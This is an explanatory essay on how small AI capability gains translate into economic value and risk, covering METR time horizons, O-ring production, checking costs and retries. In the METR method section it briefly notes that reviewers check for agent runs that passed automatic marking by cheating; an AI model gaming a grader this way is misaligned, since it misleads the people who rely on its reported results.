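# How small gains in AI capability turn into economic value and risk

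## The question and the economic ideas it needs

Companies that build AI models replace them often, and the new model is usually a little better than the old one. The value of that small improvement varies greatly from one use to another, and so does the added harm the new model could help somebody do. Economists have good tools for studying both, most of them older than the current generation of AI.

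Suppose an old AI model gets 95% of the steps in a task right and a new one gets 99%. On a one-step task, the new model succeeds only four percentage points more often, but the gain can be much larger on long tasks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still takes, gives figures for a task with 100 steps, all of which must be right. At 95% per step, the whole task succeeds 0.6% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 36.6% of the time. A buyer who needs the finished work might pay many times more for the new model, but another might pay nothing extra because a person will redo every step anyway, or because the work keeps failing for a reason unrelated to the model, such as missing data.

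In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the first kind of case to argue that spending more on bigger models can be worthwhile even when scores on short tests rise by smaller and smaller amounts. Small gains per step can turn into large gains in the length of task a model completes, and that length may be the better guide to value, since employers often pay people for their time. Their arithmetic assumes that the chance of success is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects its own mistakes. They state these assumptions openly, and their experiments test how models actually behave.

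The bigger uncertainty is economic. The length of task an AI can complete is a good guide to its value only where somebody wants tasks of that length done, can tell good work from bad at a reasonable price, and has everything else the work needs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that at first gains nothing from better AI, because it uses no AI and the improvement is too small to make it start.

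### Capability, value and risk

Capability is what a model can do. A capability gain is an improvement in a model's reliability, speed or cost, or in the length of task it can complete. If a new model gives the same answers as its predecessor at half the price, that counts as a gain, even though its test scores are the same.

The economic value that a product creates can be very different from the value that its seller captures. The value that buyers keep is called consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks this figure for AI tools, explains it by asking how much you would have to be paid to go without coffee for a month. Someone who would accept no less than $100 gets $100 of benefit a month beyond what the coffee costs.

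Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put the same question to American users of AI chatbots. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50 to give up the tools for a month. Over about 115 million adult users, that makes a consumer surplus of roughly $172 billion a year. They compare this with the main sellers' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, which was about $14.2 billion. The comparison is rough because the revenue figure comes from a forecast and leaves out sales to businesses, though nearly half of the people surveyed used the tools for work, and because the survey offer was hypothetical. Still, the gap is so large that the surplus would exceed the revenue even if the estimates were off by a good deal. The valuations were also heavily skewed, and half of the users would have given up the tools for about $11.

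By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the growth since March to new users, because the average valuation fell slightly. So total value can rise even if the typical user doesn't value the tool more.

Innovators normally capture only a small share of the value that new technology creates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only around 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. The share differs by industry. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of Nordhaus's work, contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and users benefit through lower prices, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let producers keep a large part of the benefit. A company deciding whether to train a slightly better model cares mostly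 about the value it can capture, while a government assessing what the model does for the country should consider the value it creates.

The European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The definition leaves open how to combine them. The simplest way is to multiply them, which gives the average loss expected over many repetitions. A better model can raise that average by making a harm more likely or more severe. But a frequent nuisance and a very rare disaster can have the same product, and few people regard them as equal, so it is safer to consider probability and severity separately as well as their product.

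### How one gain compares with the next

A production function gives the output for any combination of inputs. For a bakery, it gives the number of loaves made from particular amounts of flour, yeast and oven time. The marginal gain from an input is the extra output from using a little more of it while the other inputs stay the same, such as the extra loaves from one more bag of flour.

Returns are concave when the marginal gain shrinks with each equal addition, and convex when it grows. Blankets on a cold night have concave returns, because the second warms a sleeper less than the first. Dialing a telephone number is an extreme case of convex returns, because the digits are no use to the caller until the last one puts the call through.

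Much of the disagreement about whether AI progress is slowing arises because people plot different quantities. As Sinha and colleagues point out, the same series of models can show both shrinking gains in per-step accuracy and growing gains in the length of task they can complete. For any one task, a convex stretch must end because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. After that, further reliability adds value only on longer or harder tasks.

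The value of an improvement also depends on the other inputs. Two inputs are complements when each is worth more if the other is better or more plentiful, like a left shoe and a right shoe. They are substitutes when more of one reduces the need for the other, like the bus and the train to work. The parts of a single job are often complements. The economics newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the recipe, a drummer who is mostly on the beat and a programmer whose code only partly works. Gans and Goldfarb argue in *O-Ring Automation* that when the parts of a job depend on one another like this, automating one changes the value of automating the others. A firm that values each part separately will therefore miscalculate the total value of automating them.

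AI can both substitute for and complement the same person's work. A model that drafts quickly replaces the hours an analyst spends drafting, and it raises the value of the analyst's sense of what to ask for.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which buyers use two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity because many cooks switch when one becomes more expensive. Engines and tyres have an elasticity close to zero because extra tyres can't replace a missing engine. An elasticity of one is the threshold below which, in the standard models, the scarce input caps output no matter how plentiful the other input is.

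The economists Jones and Tonetti use the phrase "weak links" for this situation, in which the elasticity of substitution among the tasks that make up production is below one. A Conversable Economist blog post, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), gives the example of a car. Some of its parts could probably withstand 300 miles an hour, but others could not, and those parts limit how fast the car can go. Computing is another example. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that a desktop computer now gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

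Jones adds that weak links may make harm easier, even though they slow the benefits of AI. Nearly all of them have to be removed before output can grow rapidly, but an attacker needs to break only one, and a model that is superb at software engineering might be enough for that. This is a good reason not to treat risk as negative value. It is not conclusive, however, because an attack also has several steps, and an attacker who cannot manage one of them may fail, however good the model is at the rest.

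### Steps, tasks and jobs

Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist whose work has five steps: defining a business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. The scientist might define the question and present the findings unaided, and have AI do the three steps in between, checking only the final draft. By their definitions, the work still has five steps, but the scientist now has three tasks, because the middle steps are handed over together and checked once.

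A step is the smallest unit of work that can succeed or fail. A task is a group of steps that ends in something a person can accept or reject, and a job is the set of tasks that one worker does. In older economic models, "task" often means what Demirer and colleagues call a step, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing two studies.

The distinction between steps, tasks and jobs matters because models get better at steps, customers pay for completed tasks, and employers pay wages for jobs. Assuming that what holds at one level also holds at the next leads to a familiar mistake. As aleximas remarks, people who hear that AI could affect 80% of a job tend to picture 80% of the job disappearing. But if the other 20% still needs a person, the job may survive and even pay better.

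### A report of 40 steps

The reasoning from here on uses one example. An analyst writes a research report on the market for heat pumps in one country. The work has 40 steps, such as finding a source, copying a figure into a table, converting a currency and writing a paragraph that agrees with the table. Writing the report by hand costs $300. Alternatively, AI can attempt all 40 steps, and a person can then read the result and decide whether it is fit to send. Each check costs $50. We start by assuming that every step is equally hard for the model and that the check catches every fault. In real work, steps vary in difficulty and checks miss some faults.

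The prices are invented round numbers, but they are plausible. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, estimated costs for 220 tasks. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, at a cost of $86. Review therefore cost more relative to doing the task than it does in the heat-pump example, so the example slightly favours AI. The tasks varied widely in value, from less than $13 to more than $4,000.

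Running the model adds little to the cost. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert, before accounting for review or the quality of the result. Most of the money at stake in the example therefore pays for human work: the $300, the $50, and the cost of fixing any report that fails its check.

### The order of the estimate

The value of a capability gain is easiest to estimate in a fixed order, because each stage depends on a number from an earlier one. For example, estimating the cost of checking per usable report requires knowing how many reports are usable.

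1. **Units.** Restate the gain as a change in reliability, length of task, speed or cost. "Four points better on a test" has no price. "One wrong step in a hundred instead of five" can have one.
2. **Combination.** Work out how success on steps becomes finished work. One bad step may only dent the product, or it may ruin it, as in O-ring production, where the qualities of all the steps multiply.
3. **Checking.** Add the human time needed to find out whether the output is acceptable, and compare the total with doing the work by hand. A better model may also make it cheaper to divide the work differently between people and AI.
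4. **Market.** Ask what buyers will pay for the improvement. In some trades the answer is little. In a superstar market a slightly better seller earns far more than the next one, because each seller can serve many buyers or control large assets.
5. **Evidence.** Hold the estimate against studies of AI doing paid tasks alone and of people working with AI. If they disagree, one of the earlier stages probably contains a bad assumption.
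6. **Economy.** Scale up from the task to the country. Here the elasticity of substitution does most of the work, since it governs how far the things AI cannot do hold back the total.
7. **Harm.** Go through the same reasoning for dangerous tasks. The quantity to estimate is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing the task that comes from having the model, compared with the tools they had before. The severity of the harm then takes the place of the price.

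## Expressing a capability gain in units that matter for work

AI companies usually announce a new model with its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with fixed scoring rules. The scores are useful for ranking models but are a poor basis for estimating economic value.

Benchmark scores have a ceiling. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in 2026, lists 98% on the top tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. A later model could be much better at security work and still score 100%.

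The value of a one-point gain on a benchmark also depends on the starting score. Going from 50% to 51% removes one failure in fifty, whereas going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. Combining many benchmarks into one number, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index, can hide even more. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by field. GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trails it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. A software firm that chose the model with the higher overall score would get the one that is weaker at software engineering.

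Finally, a score leaves out time and cost. Four other units are closer to what an employer pays for: step reliability, speed, time horizon and cost per accepted result.

### Step reliability and speed

Step reliability can be measured from records of the model doing the actual work. A person or a program marks each step as right or wrong, then divides the number of correct steps by the number attempted, counting only steps whose inputs were correct. If the model copies a wrong exchange rate into the heat-pump report, every converted price will be wrong, but the model has made only one mistake.

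High reliability takes a large sample to establish. A hundred steps will barely distinguish a model that gets 99% of steps right from one that gets 97% right, because they average one mistake and three. About 300 steps without a mistake are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If a report takes 40 steps, that means checking every step of eight reports.

Gains in speed are simpler to express, as long as quality is measured too. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If the score is roughly the share of tasks done, the new model finishes about twice as many tasks per hour. Most of that gain comes from the shorter time per task rather than the seven-point rise in the score.

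How fast a person works with the model is a separate quantity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, piloted a way to measure it in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make an AI training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. An employer can put a price on the roughly 3.6 hours of a researcher's time saved, but the pilot used a single task, so the result may not carry over to other work.

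### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. It does not measure how long the model runs. AI agents (models that take many actions on their own to carry out a task) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where no reliable time exists, METR uses an estimate. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that passed the automatic marking by cheating. METR then fits a logistic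 curve, which is S-shaped, to the results, with the logarithm of human time along the bottom. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both had doubled about every seven months.

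METR published its newest results, which cover much longer tasks, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main figures, citing The Information: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older pace.

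The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do nearly everything in the task set. By May, METR was marking any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update help with this problem, though most of their human completion times are themselves estimates.

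Time horizon estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reports in a March note on its modelling assumptions that correcting one curve-fitting mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A doubling measured on one task set is therefore decent evidence of a gain, but a 20% difference between two models could easily be noise.

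### What the task set leaves out

METR's standard tasks are mostly software, machine learning and security work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. The human times come from people who start without background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so a task METR counts as two hours might take an experienced employee much less. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It has also found that agents do worse when tasks are messier and when people judge the whole result.

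The November update adds some work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

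*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates how far to discount a horizon for ordinary work. Naam, an author and investor, compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with 80% horizons on work that OpenAI and Google give to AI internally. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios depend on a chain of conversions, because METR had not measured those models directly, and real assignments probably include some that nobody could complete as stated. Applying a 33-fold discount to every office would be rash, but using METR's figure with no discount is a bigger assumption. A firm can avoid both by timing twenty or thirty of its own tasks.

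### The constant-failure-rate model

A horizon gives the success rate at one task length. To price a gain, a buyer needs the success rate at the length of their own tasks, which requires a rule for estimating it from the horizon.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent faces the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. Its chance of getting through then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon T is its half-life. On a task of length t,

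chance of success = 2^(−t/T).

Ord reasons that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more steps.

The formula gives the horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, solving 2^(−t/T) = 0.8 gives t = 0.32T, or about a third of T. For 99%, t = 0.0145T, or about a seventieth. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a full working week, would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours. Someone who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 could use the same model only for tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

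The value of a longer horizon also depends on the task's length. If T doubles, success on a task as long as the original T rises from 50% to 71%. On a task four times that long, success rises from 6% to 25%, so the model completes about four times as many. On a task a tenth as long as the original T, success rises from 93% to 97%, which a buyer might not notice.

### Whether the failure rate stays constant

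Ord has since changed his mind. Later analysts fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose shape parameter is one if the failure rate is constant and below one if the rate declines during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found a shape parameter between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans, and that Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

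With a shape of 0.6, doubling T raises success on a task of length 4T from 20% to 35%, instead of from 6% to 25%. The 80% horizon becomes about a seventh of T instead of a third. The 99% horizon changes most, falling from a seventieth of T to less than a thousandth. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Any 99% horizon quoted for a leading model therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

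Data from OpenAI allow a rough check of the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate, which implies that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on AI agents in the company's own research. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 23% without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, they finished 13% and then 35%, clearly better than the roughly 5% and 21% that a constant failure rate would predict. However, their success rate on the longer tasks grew by a factor of 2.7, less than the predicted factor of four.

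Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make agents seem less likely to fail as they get further into a task, even when the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. Agents would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 55% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 71% at one hour would imply 50% at two. The average is higher than that because agents complete few of the hard tasks at the longer length, so most of their successes are on easy ones. OpenAI's tasks certainly differ in difficulty. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

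A better test measures the agent's accuracy at each step. In the experiments behind their argument about diminishing returns, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge a task required, so that only execution could go wrong. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. Seeing earlier mistakes also affected larger models, but not models trained to reason before answering.

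Zhao ran a stricter version with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that does reason before answering. The model worked through a chain of small sums, and Zhao compared its accuracy on the same 24 sums when they were the whole task and when they were the first half of a 48-sum task. It got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three further experiments on fresh sums, one with a different model, had the same result. Most of the effect seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. On at least some of the chains, the failure rate also rose rather than declined between the first and second halves of the long task.

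These results undermine the assumption that reliability measured on short tasks holds inside long ones, though they come from small models doing artificial sums and don't settle how a leading agent behaves in an office. The half-life formula is still useful for a first estimate on tasks close to the length at which T was measured. For much shorter or longer tasks, it can be wrong by a large factor.

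### Cost per accepted result

Cost per accepted result is the total spent on a batch of work, including failed attempts, checks and repairs, divided by the number of results accepted. A team can measure it by running the model on a batch of real tasks, recording the model's charges and the time people spend checking and fixing its output, and pricing that time at their wages.

The heat-pump report shows how to convert horizons into dollar costs. Writing the report by hand takes an analyst six hours, which costs $300 at $50 an hour. Each check costs $50, and the model's charges are small enough to ignore. The table uses Ord's formula to calculate the chance of a good report, then gives the cost under two policies. The AI either tries again until a report passes, or gets one attempt and the analyst writes the report by hand if it fails.

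| 50% horizon | Chance of a good report | Cost if AI retries until it passes | Cost with one attempt, then by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 6% | $800 | $331 |
| 3 hours | 25% | $200 | $275 |
| 6 hours | 50% | $100 | $200 |
| 12 hours | 71% | $71 | $138 |
| 24 hours | 84% | $59 | $98 |

Under either policy, AI becomes worth using when its chance of success passes one in six. A firm that allows one attempt would ignore the model with a 1.5-hour horizon and keep paying $300 a report. Doubling the horizon to three hours saves the firm $25 a report, the next doubling saves another $75, and the two after that save a further $62 and $40. The added savings grow at first and then shrink, although every doubling is the same size on METR's chart.

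Retrying looks very favorable in the table because the formula treats attempts as independent, but real attempts at the same task are correlated. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose that reports divide up in the same way and that the mixed ones pass half the time. The first attempt still succeeds 50% of the time, but after one failure, a second attempt has only a one in six chance of passing. At that rate, the work a second attempt can be expected to save only offsets the extra check. The batch should therefore be real work, including the cases where the agent keeps failing.

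When checks miss faults, the total cost should also include the cost of faults that surface later, and the count of accepted results should exclude reports that turned out to be bad.

### Scores that seem to jump

Some capability gains appear sudden, and for a time many researchers thought that large models gained abilities this way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and noted that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models.

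In reply, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. If a sum with a five-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, raising accuracy per digit from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the share of correct answers from 3% to 33% to 77%. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the jump became a smooth climb. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

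Wei and colleagues had already mentioned all-or-nothing marking as a possible cause, so the two sides were closer than the titles suggest. The reply also did not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found tasks on which, even with smoother marking, models stayed at chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold.

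Both curves are useful for estimating value. A customer who needs the whole sum right gets nothing from four correct digits, so the jump is real for that customer. The smooth curve gives advance warning, because accuracy per digit was rising well before the customer had any reason to buy.

### Common errors

Comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon can create an apparent four- to sixfold gap where none exists. Figures from different versions of the task set are not quite comparable either. When METR (2026) moved to a new set in January, it acknowledged that the quantity it was estimating had changed slightly.

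It is also an error to treat equal multiples of a time horizon as equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the performance of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

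A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are, in METR's terms, a one-hour task done a thousand times, but people also mistake such sets for one long task. For a firm with that kind of work, the relevant measure is success on one-hour tasks, and a longer horizon may be worth little.

The most serious error is probably comparing models at different levels of spending. Suppose an old model succeeds half the time and a new one succeeds 71% of the time. If the old model gets four independent attempts and the best is kept, it succeeds 94% of the time, at four times the running cost. A chart comparing those four attempts with the new model's single attempt would make the worse model look better. Differences in tools, time limits and the amount of reasoning allowed before answering can distort a comparison in the same way. A fair comparison fixes the budget per task, including the cost of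 picking out the best attempt, or plots success against spending for both models. Prices should also be dated, because they fall fast enough to make last year's comparison useless.

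## How success on single steps adds up to finished work

A model that gets 95% of its steps right may be almost useless for one piece of work and almost perfect for another, depending on how the steps combine. In the heat-pump example, a wrong exchange rate can ruin the whole report, a failed search for a source just has to be repeated, and a clumsy paragraph makes the report slightly worse. Each case needs a different calculation, and using the wrong one can distort an estimate far more than a small error in measuring the model's accuracy.

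### When every step must succeed

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because the temperature at launch made one kind of them, the O-rings, malfunction. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, borrowed the name for a theory of work in which one mistake can destroy the value of everything else. His production function is

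E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here E(y) is expected output, the average over many repetitions, and n is the number of steps, which Kremer calls tasks and, for simplicity, assigns to one worker each. Each q is the quality of the work at one step, meaning the average share of the product's full value that survives that step. B is output per worker with one unit of capital when every step is done perfectly, so n × B is what the whole team could make under those conditions. The letter k stands for capital, such as machines, and α is a number between zero and one that sets how much extra capital helps. At α = 0.3, doubling the capital raises output by 23%.

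A q of 95% can describe a worker who does the step perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, one who always takes 5% off the product's value, or one who takes 10% off half the time. These workers are equally good for a buyer who cares only about the average. In the heat-pump example, every mistake ruins the product, so q is the same as step reliability.

If a good report requires 40 steps to all go right, the old model, which gets each step right 95% of the time, has a 13% chance of producing one (0.95^40). The new model gets each step right 99% of the time, which raises the chance to 67% (0.99^40), about five times as high.

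You can get nearly the same answer more quickly from the average number of mistakes. Over 40 steps, the old model makes two mistakes on average and the new one makes 0.4. If the average is m, the chance of making none is about e^(−m), which gives 14% for the old model and 67% for the new one. The chance of success falls to one half when the average reaches 0.69 mistakes. This is why, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, a model with 99% reliability per step falls below one half at 69 steps. With 99.9% reliability, that would happen at 693 steps. Ord's half-life formula uses the same arithmetic, with minutes in place of steps.

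Taking logarithms shows how output responds to small gains. The product becomes a sum:

ln E(y) = α ln k + ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ + ln(nB)

A 1% rise in one q therefore raises output by 1%, and a 1% rise in all of them raises it by about n%. When n is large, compounding makes the increase noticeably larger than n%. Raising every step from 95% to 95.95%, a 1% rise, multiplies the number of good 40-step reports by 1.01^40, or about 1.49. Output rises even more if the firm can adjust its capital. Workers who make fewer mistakes waste less machine time, so the firm profits from giving them more machines, and output then rises by about n/(1 − α)%. With α at one third, this approximation gives a 60% increase for a 40-step process instead of 40%.

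The same formula explains why good workers end up together. Suppose two firms each make a two-step product, and two workers have a quality of 0.9 and two have a quality of 0.6. If each firm hires one of each, both get 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the full value, for a total of 1.08. If one firm hires both good workers, the total is 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17. Grouping workers this way gives a higher total for any two different qualities a and b, because a² + b² exceeds 2ab by (a − b)². The gain from a slightly better worker at one step is proportional to the product of the qualities at all the others, so the firm with the best staff gains most and outbids the rest. Kremer uses this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, though he accepts that such facts may have other causes.

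Improving one step is worth more to a buyer of AI when the other steps are already reliable. Suppose a report takes 40 steps, all of which must succeed, and a new model is available for only one of them, raising its success rate from 95% to 99%. If the other 39 steps each succeed 95% of the time, the chance of a good report rises by half a percentage point. If they each succeed 99% of the time, it rises by 2.7 points, so the same improvement is worth about five times as much.

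In Kremer's model, firms can also choose how complicated a product to make, and firms with better workers can profitably attempt products with more steps. Part of the value of a better AI model may therefore come from work that nobody would have given to the old one. A calculation based on the same 40-step report leaves out that value.

The order of the steps matters if workers can spot a mistake and stop. A mistake at the end wastes all the work before it, so the best workers belong there. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. A firm with two AI models at different prices could likewise use the better, more expensive one for the last steps, as long as it catches mistakes when they happen. If mistakes go unnoticed until the end, a bad first step wastes as much work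 as a bad last one.

The number of steps is meaningful only alongside the reliability of each step. Kremer points out that a waiter's job may count as one task with a quality of 0.97, or as three (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the check) with a quality of about 0.99 each. Splitting a step in two on paper does not make the work riskier, but measuring reliability on large steps and then counting small ones makes it look riskier than it is.

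### When one success is enough

Kremer also mentions a case with the opposite logic, in which an airline puts two people in a cockpit and one serves as a backup for the other. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. The same four workers should now pair up differently, with one good worker in each pair, because a good backup helps least when the other worker seldom fails. Two mixed pairs have 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92 expected successes, compared with 0.99 + 0.84 = 1.83 if the good workers stay together.

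Each further attempt adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. Retries can also make up for lower reliability. Eight independent attempts by the old model at the heat-pump report give a 67% chance of at least one good report, the same as a single attempt by the new model. If attempts cost pennies and a good report is easy to recognise, the new model's advantage is worth only the price of the seven extra attempts.

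That second condition is often the hard one. Suppose a checker accepts every good report but also lets through 5% of the bad ones. Only 75% of the old model's accepted reports will be good, compared with 98% of the new model's. More attempts produce more accepted reports but don't change those shares. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, only 17% of accepted reports will be good. Failed attempts must also be harmless, so retrying doesn't work for payments that could go to the wrong account.

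In mathematics, retrying can achieve a lot when checking takes almost no effort. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof took months of guided work with Anthropic's model Claude and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could read that in a reasonable time, but Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

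Checking the proof by computer took little time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checking program accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A second, independently written program took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads. People still had to confirm that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not something that merely resembled it. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where it takes up two lines. Confirming the statement would have taken the same effort for a proof of any length.

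When results are this easy to check, a success rate too low to keep a consultant in business can still be acceptable. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 groups of open problems after giving an internal model about 4,000 to try, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert that very roughly to $100 to $1,000 a result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about eleven times more, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for a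 solution to an open problem.

The 9% is a rate across different problems, so it can't be used to estimate what eleven attempts at a single problem would achieve. Only 42% of the results came with complete Lean certificates, the check that takes the least effort, so experts still need to read the rest. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

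Retrying adds to experts' work when they have to do all the checking, as in an earlier test called First Proof. It set ten research problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes their solutions as hard to verify without expert review. The organisers found that models available early in 2026 confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, the news site The Sociable reported. Asking for another ten proofs would have doubled the number the experts had to read. Epoch AI uses an automatic verifier on its own set of open problems. Each model gets four runs at a problem, the verifier judges the answers, and a mathematician confirms the solutions that pass, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026), so experts don't have to review every attempt.

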